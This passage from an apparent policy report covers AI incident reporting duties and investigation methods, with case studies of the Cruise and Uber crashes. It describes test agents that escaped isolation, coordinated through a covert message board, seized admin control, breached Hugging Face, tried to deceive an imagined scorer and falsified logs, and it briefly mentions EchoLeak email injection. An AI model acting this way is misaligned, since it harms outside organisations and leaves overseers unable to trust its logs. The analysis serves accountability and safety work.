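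The first people to warn are those who may be relying on the system. Nurses need to know within minutes that the alert is off, and a patient whose appointment the agent cancelled needs a call before the day of the appointment. The agencies also advise telling organisations whose systems an agent compromised, even if they were not its final target. Legal notices follow their own rules and should not delay these warnings.

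Detection and reporting of recent failures have been slow. TechRadar reports that a false tip from one of Anthropic's models to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days, and that OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare breach 84 days after it happened. The 84 days include any time between discovery and notification, so they don't measure detection alone.

### Conditions for restarting

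Pressure to restart begins as soon as the system stops, particularly if nurses are doing extra rounds. The agencies recommend rebuilding from trusted copies, fixing or reporting the weaknesses the agent exploited, and checking that the monitors, logs, network limits and shutdown mechanism work. Someone should then record the decision to restart and the remaining risk the organisation accepts.

They also suggest replaying the incident to see whether the new controls would have caught it. This is a useful minimum, but a single success is weak evidence when an agent may take a different route each time. By the rule of three, controls that catch the agent in all 30 of 30 independent replays could still miss up to about 10% of such attempts. Replays also don't test whether the controls would catch a different kind of incident.

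For the deterioration alert, the hospital might require that a test page reach every ward and that a nurse confirm each page names the right patient. It could then run the alert alongside the bedside checks for two days and withdraw the extra nurses one ward at a time. If the alert stopped sending pages again, the nurses on the remaining wards would still be checking patients at the bedside.

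## Deciding whether, when and to whom to report

Most reporting deadlines start when someone becomes aware of an event, often long before anyone understands it. A hospital whose patient deterioration alert fails may therefore miss a legal deadline before the alert is running again. The hospital and its supplier may also have to report the same fault separately, to different authorities.

The table lists the main duties in the EU and the US. Days are calendar days unless marked otherwise.

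| Rule | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Published? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system | Serious incident | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | National market surveillance authority | Not routinely | Probably covers no system until December 2027 or August 2028 |
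| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Provider of the model | Serious incident | "Without undue delay"; 2, 5, 10 or 15 days under a voluntary code | AI Office | Not routinely | In force; the AI Office can enforce it since August 2026 |
| EU medical device rules | Manufacturer | Incident that led, or might have led, to death or serious harm to health | 15 days; 10 for a death or unexpected serious harm; 2 for a serious public health threat | National device authority | Safety notices are, most reports are not | In force |
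| US medical device rules | Manufacturer | Device may have contributed to death or serious injury, or had a malfunction likely to do so if it recurs | 30 days; 5 working days if the public needs urgent protection | FDA | Yes, with redactions | In force |
| US medical device rules | Hospital | Device may have contributed to death or serious injury | 10 working days | Manufacturer, and for a death also the FDA | Yes, with redactions, if the FDA receives it | In force |
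| NHTSA's Standing General Order | Manufacturers and operators named in the order | Crash with automated driving or driver assistance in use up to 30 seconds before | 5 days for severe crashes; the 15th of the next month for lesser crashes of driverless systems | NHTSA | Monthly, with redactions | In force; renewal requested in May 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developer | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, a suitable authority such as the police | No, only anonymised yearly summaries | In force |
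| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developer | Same definition as SB 53 | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Not individually | Begins on 1 January 2027 |
| US critical infrastructure cyber rule | Organisations in critical sectors, mostly larger ones | Substantial cyber incident, or a ransom payment | 72 hours; 24 hours for a ransom payment | CISA | No | Proposed in 2024; apparently not yet in force |

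The deadlines start at different moments. In the European Commission's consolidated text of Article 73, the 15 days are an outer limit. A provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have done so, and it may send an incomplete report first. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, starts its deadline earlier. Its *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) explains that a media report or a lawsuit alleging a crash is enough, whether or not the company has verified it. Under the US device rules, a hospital counts as aware once any of its medical staff has the relevant information. If a nurse connects a death to the silent alert, the ten working days start then, even if the hospital's risk manager hears about it a week later.

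The Act itself sets no deadline in days for reporting incidents involving general-purpose models with systemic risk (broadly, the most capable ones). act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists deadlines of two days for serious disruption of infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The provider then sends updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

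### When Article 73 takes effect

Chapter IX of the Act, which includes Article 73, began to apply in August 2026, and the article sets no separate start date. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) gave that month as the start of the reporting duty. But in July 2026, lawmakers postponed the sections of Chapter III that determine which systems are high-risk and what their providers must do.

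The reporting duty in Article 73 exists, but it covers only "high-risk AI systems", and the rule that makes a system high-risk does not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. On the most natural reading, no provider has to report anything under Article 73 before then. A regulator could object that lawmakers did not change Article 73 itself, but it would struggle to show that any particular system was already legally high-risk.

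Some systems may stay outside the duty for much longer. Under Article 111's transitional rules, the Act covers a high-risk system already on the market when the rules start only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline in 2030. A private company's recruitment software from 2026 could therefore remain exempt for years if its supplier makes only small updates.

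The Commission also seems not to have finished its guidance on Article 73, so providers still can't be sure how it will interpret terms such as "irreversible" disruption. The Act required the guidance by 2 August 2025, but the Commission published only a draft, on 26 September, and took comments until 7 November. Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from August 2026 (*European Commission publishes draft guidance*).

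### What Article 73 leaves to other laws

Even when Article 73 applies in full, two of its paragraphs will mean that many events are reported under other laws. For medical devices, paragraph 10 leaves deaths and injuries to the device authorities and keeps only breaches of fundamental rights under the AI Act. Such a breach could occur if a triage tool systematically ranked patients of one ethnic group lower.

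Paragraph 9 does the same for systems with a listed use, such as credit scoring or running critical infrastructure, if the provider is subject to another EU law with equivalent reporting duties. A bank that builds its own credit-scoring software is a likely example, because EU financial law already requires banks to report major computer incidents. The exemption depends on the provider's duties, not the deployer's, so it would apparently not apply if the bank bought the software from a company without such duties. The same failure could then produce two reports.

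These exemptions spare companies from describing the same event twice, and a device authority is better able than a general AI regulator to judge a missed stroke. But no single authority will see all the failures. If the same image-analysis component misses strokes in a hospital and cracks in a gas pipeline, the reports may go to two agencies that have no reason to compare them.

### Three events under these rules

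Suppose the stroke triage tool misses a blocked artery, the radiologist reaches the scan 50 minutes later, and the patient dies. In the EU, the manufacturer must tell the national device authority within ten days of learning of the death. In the US, the hospital has ten working days to tell the FDA and the manufacturer, and the manufacturer then has 30 days to file its own report. If both use all their time, the manufacturer's report arrives about 44 days after the death.

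The hospital may not realise it has anything to report. A tool with 90% sensitivity misses one blocked artery in ten even when it works as advertised, so staff may see the miss as normal. But the US rule requires a report if the device may have contributed to the death, even if it didn't malfunction, and the hospital doesn't have to prove that faster treatment would have saved the patient.

The older device rules also cover some cases in which nobody was hurt, which makes them stricter about near misses than the AI Act or SB 53. The silent alert was not a serious incident under the AI Act because the nurse stepped in. If the alert is a medical device, the manufacturer would probably have to report it in the EU, because it might have led to a death, and in the US, because the same malfunction could easily kill someone if it happened again. The US hospital would not have to report it.

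In the second event, a driverless taxi in the US knocks a cyclist over, and she goes home with a bruised knee. The operator must report the crash within five days because the car struck a "vulnerable road user", which includes anyone on foot or on a bicycle. It would also have to report if the car had braked without reason and a motorcyclist behind had swerved and fallen, because contributing to a crash counts as involvement. In the EU, any report would fall under vehicle law.

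Manufacturers may never learn of a crash involving driver assistance, which requires a person to keep watching the road. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* notes that many of these cars record little data and belong to private owners. If the driver doesn't mention that the system was on, the crash may go unreported. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* criticised the 2025 version of the order for doing little about such underreporting.

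The White House budget office must approve data collections like the one under NHTSA's order. Its last approval, from March 2023, was for three years, and NHTSA asked for another three in May 2026. Nobody has to answer a federal information request without a valid approval number, so a company might use a gap in approval to defend its failure to report. NHTSA also plans to turn the order into a formal regulation.

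In the third event, software that balances a regional power grid disconnects 60,000 homes for three hours, with no attacker involved. Suppose this happens in the EU in 2028. Article 73 covers disruption of critical infrastructure only if it is serious and irreversible. Staff restored the power the same evening, so the outage alone is probably not reportable under the Act. If a patient at home died because a breathing machine lost power, the provider would have ten days to report the death, unless paragraph 9 exempted the provider. The grid operator would still have to notify the authorities under NIS 2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, which requires an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72.

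A US utility must tell the Department of Energy about a large outage within hours, whatever the cause. The planned CISA rule would probably not apply to a plain malfunction, because the law behind it concerns events that endanger systems or data "without lawful authority". It would apply if an attacker had manipulated the software. It is unclear whether the rule would cover an AI agent that used its own valid login to do something nobody wanted.

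### Cruise's report of a pedestrian crash

Even a clear duty to report fails if the report leaves out the most important fact. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over while she was trapped underneath, dragging her about six metres.

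Cruise's written reports to NHTSA described the collision but not the dragging. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm hired by Cruise and General Motors, found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise met officials the next day. In those meetings, staff tried to play the full video and let it "speak for itself", but poor internet connections interrupted it, and staff did not point out what happened after the impact. California's vehicle regulator said it learned of the dragging from another agency.

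The regulator suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days after the crash. The financial penalties came later:

| Authority | Date | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| California Public Utilities Commission | June 2024 | $112,500 |
| NHTSA | September 2024 | $1.5 million |
| US Department of Justice | November 2024 | $500,000, with an admission that Cruise had filed a false report |

Cruise's penalties total about $2.1 million, a small sum for a company that had cost General Motors billions. Losing its permits did much more damage. Cruise stopped its driverless service across the US, and General Motors ended its funding of the robotaxi business in December 2024. The case gives other operators good reason to disclose fully, but mostly because regulators had the video and could discover the omission.

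NHTSA has since relaxed the timetable. Cruise had to send its first report within a day and an update after ten days, while the current order allows five days for the first report and requires updates only when a company receives new information. Neither change would have mattered here, because Cruise already had the facts. Outsiders could find a similar omission hard to spot in the published data, because a company can ask NHTSA to keep three fields confidential, including the free-text narrative where it would describe an event like the dragging.

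Some commenters on the 2026 renewal wanted independent verification of reports. NHTSA declined, saying that checking first would delay the reports and that it already compares them with police reports, media coverage and complaints. Fast, unverified reports make sense as an early warning, but the Cruise case suggests that NHTSA should routinely ask for the raw video and vehicle data after a severe crash, because the people who write the summary may have reasons to keep it short.

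### The Hugging Face breach in California and Brussels

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, compared the OpenAI agents' breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 with the definition of a critical safety incident that California shares with New York and Illinois. Nobody was hurt, so only the category for models that deceive their developers could apply, and all of its conditions must hold:

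| Condition | Did the breach meet it? |
|---|---|
| The model used deceptive techniques against its developer to get round controls or monitoring | Arguably. The agents bypassed restrictions to obtain test answers, but in July nobody outside OpenAI knew whether they had tried to hide it |
| This happened outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour | Probably. The test measured hacking skill on a set task, not attacks on real companies |
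| It demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk | Doubtful. The damage was limited and far from mass injury |

At a hearing on 10 August, an official of California's Office of Emergency Services said that the breach "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Later that month, an investigation published by METR found that the agents had falsified parts of their activity logs. This finding makes the first condition look much easier to meet. But a 15-day period starting from OpenAI's public disclosure on 21 July would have ended on 5 August, before anyone outside had this evidence.

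Arnold and Llerena's main criticism is that a developer has to know the results of an investigation before it can tell whether it must report. This seems right, and the requirement also gives developers a reason not to investigate too closely. Developers could apply a simpler trigger, such as an agent gaining access to another organisation's systems without permission, without having to make a judgement about deception or catastrophe. California's emergency office disagrees that the law is too narrow, and told Mission Local that the legislature never meant it to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

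TVN24's *OpenAI i Anthropic muszą złożyć wyjaśnienia. UE reaguje na incydenty z AI* quotes a Commission official as saying that OpenAI and Anthropic had each told the EU about their incidents before making them public. The AI Office gained its enforcement powers only on 2 August, so it could not have fined either company at that point for staying silent.

OpenAI's later reporting record is less complete. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, the company filed no formal report about RubyGems, a software registry that outside researchers say its agents targeted in May. OpenAI said that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm any attempt to exploit security flaws.

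Accounts conflict on whether OpenAI reported another case, in which thousands of agents used a German website for developers as a message board, making 14,666 edits. After researchers published their findings, a Commission spokesman confirmed that OpenAI had sent an incident report, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026). Euractiv wrote 11 days later that OpenAI had not reported the case. The spokesman may have meant the report on Hugging Face.

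It is also unclear how far the EU duty extends. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers think the Act's exemption for research and testing covers tests like OpenAI's. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be. The agents in that breach used GPT-5.6 Sol as well as an unreleased model. A developer will probably have a stronger case for not reporting a future incident that involves only an unreleased model.

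Constantin cites a Euronews report that the European Commission's AI Office found the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information. The Next Web could not independently verify the report. Such requests let a regulator investigate an incident it learned about from a newspaper, so the EU depends less on the exact reporting threshold than California does.

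### Confidential reporting in aviation

A law can require a company to report a crash, but a duty to report mistakes that left no trace is much harder to enforce. Aviation relies on a different arrangement for such mistakes. In December 1974, an airliner hit a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood a landing instruction, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had narrowly survived the same mistake and told their own company, but no system existed for warning other airlines.

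The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up what became the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences, so the FAA handed the system to NASA, which has no power over them. NASA removes the names from each report and returns a dated slip to the sender. If the FAA later finds that a pilot broke a rule, it waives the fine or suspension as long as the pilot can show that they reported within ten days. The waiver doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents, and pilots whom the FAA has found in violation in the previous five years can't claim it.

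*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, by Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim, compares reporting systems in nine US industries and describes the aviation system as the gold standard for voluntary reporting. That system has received more than two million reports and revealed hazards that no other source had. The number of reports shows that pilots trust the system, but it is weaker evidence that the system prevents accidents, because flying also became safer for many other reasons.

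Mandatory reporting can produce more reports and may also reduce harm. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that manufacturers file 90% of the reports in the FDA's central database because the law requires it. They also cite a study of laws that make companies report data breaches to state attorneys general. Complaints of identity theft fell by 10.1% on average, possibly because companies improved their security to avoid having to report. Some states exempted thefts of encrypted data, and companies used this exemption even when the thief had also taken the key. Complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole.

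Wei and Heim conclude that one reporting system can rarely serve both accountability and learning, since people do not voluntarily report their mistakes to an agency that will punish them. An AI regulator would therefore need a compulsory channel for serious harm and a separate, protected one for everything else.

Copying the aviation model for AI may still fail. The US railway regulator set up a similar system, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some of those left because they thought it ineffective. AI developers compete fiercely, share little about their models and have almost no unions, which help run some of aviation's other reporting programmes. Hospitals look more promising because US law has let them send confidential reports to patient safety organisations since 2005. Courts generally cannot use those reports against them, and a hospital could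 already report an AI near miss this way.

### Should near misses be reportable?

Two sets of proposals differ mainly on whether reporting should be mandatory. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (September 2026) recommends that mandatory reporting cover near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use. It also recommends independent investigations of serious cases, rules on which data developers must keep, more reliable ways of tracing an agent to its developer, and checks that companies carry out their repairs and share the lessons. Wei and Heim report that near-miss systems are usually voluntary but can be mandatory, and that experts agree these systems should not punish people who report themselves.

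Companies that report a near miss may fear that a victim's lawyer will use the report against them after a later accident. GovAI suggests testing safe harbours, which would give some legal protection to companies that report early and candidly. In 2024, IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposed that companies should not face legal liability as a result of taking part in a reporting scheme.

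The US law behind the planned CISA rule keeps a company's report out of court, but a victim can still obtain the company's logs and sue over the harm. That seems a fair exchange. Protecting the company from liability for the harm would go much further than aviation does, because the FAA's waiver covers an individual's fine or suspension, not an airline's liability to injured passengers. No protection should cover a false report like Cruise's.

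Developers want to protect trade secrets, and a detailed report on a security flaw could help attackers. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, according to the summary in *SB 53*. The exemption protects developers, but it also prevents outsiders from seeing whether anyone files reports. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee in California's lower house, said in August that it was unclear whether any company was complying. Removing names protects confidentiality less than it does in aviation, because only a handful of companies build frontier models and the details of an incident would often identify the developer.

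NHTSA publishes every crash report with the company's name but redacts personal details and some business information. An AI regulator could make a similar compromise by immediately publishing the date, the kind of system and the harm, and withholding the technical details until the developer has fixed the flaw. Wei and Heim's analysis is of limited help here because it leaves out security incidents, where publishing details is most dangerous.

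The last objection is that regulators would receive more reports than they could handle. NHTSA refused to require reports of near misses because of the burden on companies. It expects about 9,600 reports a year under the current order, which at two hours each would take about ten full-time staff across the whole industry. Wei and Heim cite an estimate from healthcare that near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events. About 6,500 of the expected reports concern severe crashes, so if the 300-to-1 ratio of near misses to severe crashes held on the roads, companies would file almost two million near-miss reports a year, which would take about 2,000 full-time staff.

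A single hospital could flood a regulator with reports. If it separately reported each of the 1,709 sepsis cases that Epic's original model missed, the regulator would learn very little after the first few, whereas the miss rate, reported every quarter, would reveal the problem at once. Individual reports are more useful for failures that nobody expected, such as an alert that stops firing after an update. Arnold and Llerena similarly propose basing the duty to report on what would most change the public's or the government's understanding of a risk.

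A narrow reporting trigger would produce few reports from frontier developers. Anthropic's review of its test runs found only six with break-ins at real organisations. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) says that regulators can match the required paperwork to the event's severity, so a near miss might need only a one-page form.

GovAI's case for mandatory near-miss reporting is convincing for the few companies that build the most capable models, if the law defines a near miss by something easy to observe, such as unauthorised access to an outside system. The case is much weaker for thousands of hospitals and their staff. They would have to judge what might have happened to a patient, and might stop recording doubtful cases if every record created a legal duty to report, so a protected voluntary channel suits them better.

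Many reports will never reach an authority directly. In a European Commission poll cited by Wei and Heim, 81% of consumers who reported a problem with a product told the shop or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and only 10% told a public authority. Similarly, a nurse who notices a silent alert will probably call the supplier's helpline. The hospital's contract should therefore require the supplier to log the time of these calls, pass them to whoever files the reports it must make by law, and tell the hospital when other customers report the same fault.

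## Investigating the causes of an incident

After the nurse's call, the supplier's engineers might find the bug in the deterioration alert within an hour. They would still not know why their tests missed it, why the update went to every hospital on the same evening, or why no alarm sounded when the pages stopped. An investigator tries to answer questions like these by working backwards from the last error to the conditions that allowed it.

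Investigators could keep asking questions, through the supplier's budget to the health service's purchasing rules. They can practically stop when nobody could change the next condition, or when changing it would not have made the harm less likely.

### Fault trees

Engineers at Bell Laboratories devised the fault tree in the early 1960s to study the launch controls of a US missile. The investigator writes the harm at the top and asks what must have happened just before it. An AND gate joins events that all had to happen, and an OR gate joins alternatives, any of which would have been enough. For the silent alert, with invented probabilities for one night, the tree might be:

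- **A deteriorating patient gets no help in time (AND)**
  - The alert sends no page (OR)
    - Faulty update: 0.1%
    - Broken link to the patient records: 0.2%
    - Paging service down: 0.2%
  - Nobody notices the silence: 80%
  - No nurse happens to check the patient in time: 50%

If the events are independent, the chance of the harm is about 0.5% × 80% × 50%, or 0.2%. Fixing the bug reduces it only to 0.16%, because the alert can fall silent in two other ways. If regular test pages cut the chance of an unnoticed silence from 80% to 2%, the chance of the harm falls to 0.005%, even with the bug in place.

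To build the tree, an investigator needs time-stamped logs from each component, synchronized clocks, and a history of software versions. Conditions such as a rushed launch or an understaffed ward are hard to represent in the tree. They make several events more likely at once, which also violates the assumption that events are independent.

### The classification used in aviation

Aviation investigators use the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) to identify the conditions that contributed to an unsafe act. Ezell and colleagues list its four levels, from lowest to highest: the unsafe act itself, such as a pilot's slip; the preconditions for that act; unsafe supervision; and organisational influences. The investigator starts with the act and looks for contributing conditions at each level above.

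Most of the evidence for the upper levels is in rosters, training files, procedures and interviews. For AI systems, Sidhu and colleagues would also keep records of design changes after launch, the safeguards in place, and how people approved or escalated decisions.

### The death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, published its report in November 2019. It reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data:

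| Seconds before impact | What the software did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected an object and classified it as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switched between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | Classified it as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | Went back to "other" |
| 1.2 | Classified it as a bicycle in the car's path, recognised the danger, and held back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alarm and began to slow gently |

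The car was travelling at about 70 km/h when it first detected the pedestrian, roughly 100 metres away. A car at that speed can stop in about 27 metres if it brakes hard. But each time the software changed its classification of her, it discarded her previous positions, so it could not work out that she was moving steadily towards the car's lane. The software also did not account for pedestrians who cross the road away from a crossing.

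Uber had added the one-second delay to stop the car from braking for false alarms. It relied on the operator to intervene during that second, but the software did not warn her when the delay began. Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking while Uber's software was driving. Volvo later ran 20 simulations of the crash with that braking on, and the car avoided the collision in 17.

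The operator was watching her phone and looked up about a second before the impact. The four levels of HFACS put her error in context:

| Level | What the NTSB found |
|---|---|
| Unsafe act | The operator looked at her phone instead of the road |
| Preconditions | A monotonous task, software that held back braking without a warning, and no factory emergency braking |
| Unsafe supervision | Uber had gone from two operators per car to one, and managers rarely checked the video of operators at work |
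| Organisational influences | Uber's test division had no safety department or formal safety plan, and Arizona supervised the tests too loosely |

If Uber had concluded only that the operator was distracted, it could have dismissed her and banned phones. But it already had a rule against phones, and the next operator would have done the same dull job alone, with nobody checking.

The explanation that the software misclassified her leads to a better repair, but one that is still too narrow. Engineers could have taught the software to recognise people pushing bicycles across a road. But the next unfamiliar object might be a wheelchair or a fallen ladder, and the software would again have discarded the object's track and delayed braking.

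The full account supports changes that would help regardless of what the object is or who is operating the car. The car can keep tracking and brake for objects it can't classify, its factory braking can stay on, and managers can check whether operators are watching the road. A working safety department might have questioned the one-second delay before anyone was hurt.

The NTSB still named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's weak risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable, while the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. A single "probable cause" makes it easy for readers to stop at the lowest level. At the upper levels, however, an investigator can find a "poor safety culture" behind almost any accident in hindsight, so a finding is more useful when it refers to something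 specific, such as the decision to remove the second operator.

### A framework for AI agents

HFACS treats the software in Tempe as part of the operator's surroundings. That is awkward when the software itself chooses the actions, as an agent does. Ezell and colleagues adapt the idea of a chain of causes to agents, with three kinds of cause. Suppose the scheduling agent has cancelled appointments for urgent patients:

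| Kind of cause | What it covers | Possible cause here | Records that would show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training data and feedback, training methods, the provider's standing instructions, and the code that connects the model to its tools | An update to that code cut off the column marked "urgent" | Change logs, software and model version, standing instructions, system documentation |
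| Contextual factors | The task, the tools and the information available | Staff asked for "the shortest possible list", and the agent's account could cancel anything | The user's request, documents the agent read, tool permissions, error messages |
| Cognitive errors | Failures in observing, understanding, deciding or acting | The agent took a missed phone call to mean that the patient no longer needed treatment | The model's written reasoning, and its actions in order |

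The framework uses "cognitive" only as a label for a visible fault in behaviour and does not assume that an agent thinks like a person. The label is useful because different faults need different repairs. If the agent never received the "urgent" column, the column has to be restored, whereas better instructions about urgent patients might help if the agent read the column and cancelled the appointments anyway.

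Several factors in a system can combine in ways the developer did not foresee. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI suggested that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, may have combined to cause the problem. An investigator who tests one change at a time, or relies on a change log that records only the latest update, could miss such a cause.

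EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot that a malicious email could exploit. Outsiders know what the email did but not why it worked. Copilot may have treated the hidden text as its user's request, or identified it as coming from someone else and followed it anyway. Ezell and colleagues would need the activity logs, the model's reasoning and Microsoft's change logs to determine which happened and whether the fix was adequate.

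### What happened at Hugging Face

The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face is the most thoroughly documented incident involving agents. OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can exploit a given software flaw. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and the agents were supposed to be isolated from the internet and from one another.

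About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages through a shared service that supplied software packages. Some reached the internet and found login details that other people had exposed there. Between 11 and 13 July, about 700 agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face. They ran their code on 41 of its servers and copied four private code repositories.

OpenAI connected its agents with the attack only on 20 July. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI made the connection when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so.

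OpenAI's technical report of 26 August describes warnings dating back to May, when agents in training began leaving notes for one another in the same service. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym test and the agents' improvised message board, but the on-call team advised that the test could continue. On 4 July the agents' traffic crashed the service. OpenAI found that agents had taken administrator control of the service. The company then rebuilt it and resumed testing on 7 July.

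Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says OpenAI missed and failed to act on several warnings. OpenAI's own wording is milder: some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The sequence of events supports Axios' account, because staff had already linked the messages to the test two weeks before the attack.

### Two investigations of the breach

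OpenAI investigated the breach itself and invited two staff members of METR and one of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to examine the agents' behaviour. Their report is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

| | OpenAI | METR and Redwood |
|---|---|---|
| People | Teams across the company, lawyers and the security firm CrowdStrike | Three researchers |
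| Time | About five weeks before publication | Six days at OpenAI's offices |
| Period covered | April to July | 26 June to 13 July, with almost all data from 7 July or later |
| Evidence | Its own networks, training records and test records | About 1,300 transcripts, more than 70,000 messages and files, and interviews with nine researchers |
| Control over the text | Its own | OpenAI could remove non-public information |

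Both investigations found that impossible tasks led the agents to look for other routes. The 198 tasks that no model had ever solved were 22% of the 898 tasks, but 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. This may be partly because agents ran for longer when they were stuck on a task, and OpenAI found that agents with more time to reason were more likely to join the board.

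OpenAI also traced the behaviour to training. It had trained the main model, an internal research model, to be persistent and to work with other agents. In some training tasks, agents had earned rewards for working around a broken or missing tool, and one had copied a hidden answer. Such probing became more frequent over a training run that contributed to the model.

Wijk and colleagues found that a mistaken belief explained much of what the agents did. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers to their tasks without solving them. They thought a second check would read their transcripts and disqualify them, so they looked for a way to deceive it. OpenAI had not set up any such check, and the agents could have passed by submitting those answers.

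Under the framework for agents, the false belief was a cognitive error, the impossible tasks were a contextual factor and the rewards in training were a system factor. Correcting only the belief would be as weak a remedy as dismissing the operator in Tempe. With the belief corrected, the agents might have left Hugging Face alone, but they would have cheated on the test and OpenAI would have trusted the scores. Removing the impossible tasks goes further, but it leaves a model that will look for forbidden workarounds the next time a tool breaks.

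### Where the accounts differ

OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions. Hugging Face reached a similar view in its own investigation, according to Fortune (2026), and an employee who worked on it said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked. Their explanation fits the agents' behaviour better, since agents that could already produce the answers had little reason to steal them. The explanation affects the choice of fix, because restricting access to the answers would not stop an agent that is trying to deceive the scorer.

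The reports also differ on whether the agents altered the evidence. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, in which an agent had falsified the record of some commands or their results. Both statements could be true if OpenAI's monitors use a separate record, but neither report settles this. All the alterations the outside researchers found were small, obvious tests, though the researchers could not rule out better-hidden ones.

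The agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well the safeguards worked, and how OpenAI had investigated and planned its repairs. It also excluded the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's systems. The account of the training causes therefore comes only from OpenAI.

Nobody outside OpenAI has examined why the on-call team let the test continue on 27 June, or who decided it was safe to resume on 7 July. The company says it is still reviewing its handling of such incidents. These decisions fall under supervision and organisation, the levels at which the NTSB found its most useful lessons about Uber.

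### Outputs that do not repeat

An agent may behave differently each time an investigator replays an incident, whereas a crash investigator can expect much the same result from retesting a brake. An investigator needs about 300 replays to be reasonably sure of seeing a failure that occurs in 1% of runs, according to the rule of three.

To show that a condition contributed to the failure, an investigator has to compare replays with and without it. Suppose the scheduling agent wrongly cancels appointments in 10% of replays with the vague request and 2% with a clearer one. The investigator would need about 140 replays of each request to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a standard statistical test. Each replay has to reproduce the model version, settings, documents and state of the booking system, which is why Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep all of these.

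In experiments after the breach, OpenAI reported that its models' tendency to break into systems during ExploitGym fell more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software of a commercial product. OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary, and the outside researchers' scope did not include checking its report.

Replays also require a model that investigators can still run. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model behind about 95% of the agents, so Wijk and colleagues could not query it. Restricting access to a model that has just attacked another company is sensible, but it prevents experiments that could show why the model did so. Ezell and colleagues suggest giving investigators secure access, for instance on the developer's premises. A provider that replaces its models every few months would have to keep a sealed copy of the old one.

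### Stated reasoning and AI analysts

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and investigators rely heavily on it. Ezell and colleagues cite evidence that this reasoning does not always match the process that produced the answer. They also cite an experiment in which penalising a model for reasoning about cheating led it to hide the undesirable behaviour. Investigators should therefore check a model's stated motives against its actions, as in the case of the agents that sought the scorer after they already had the answers.

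The volume of text creates another problem. The three outside researchers could not read 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, so they gave most of the work to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, but Wijk and colleagues caught them inventing differences between datasets, overlooking data and adopting the viewpoint of the agent under investigation. GPT-5.6 Sol had also powered about 5% of the attacking agents, and the researchers could not rule out that it had misled them. Having people read a small random sample would give some protection, but they could still miss a rare event in the rest.

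### Keeping logs that contain private data

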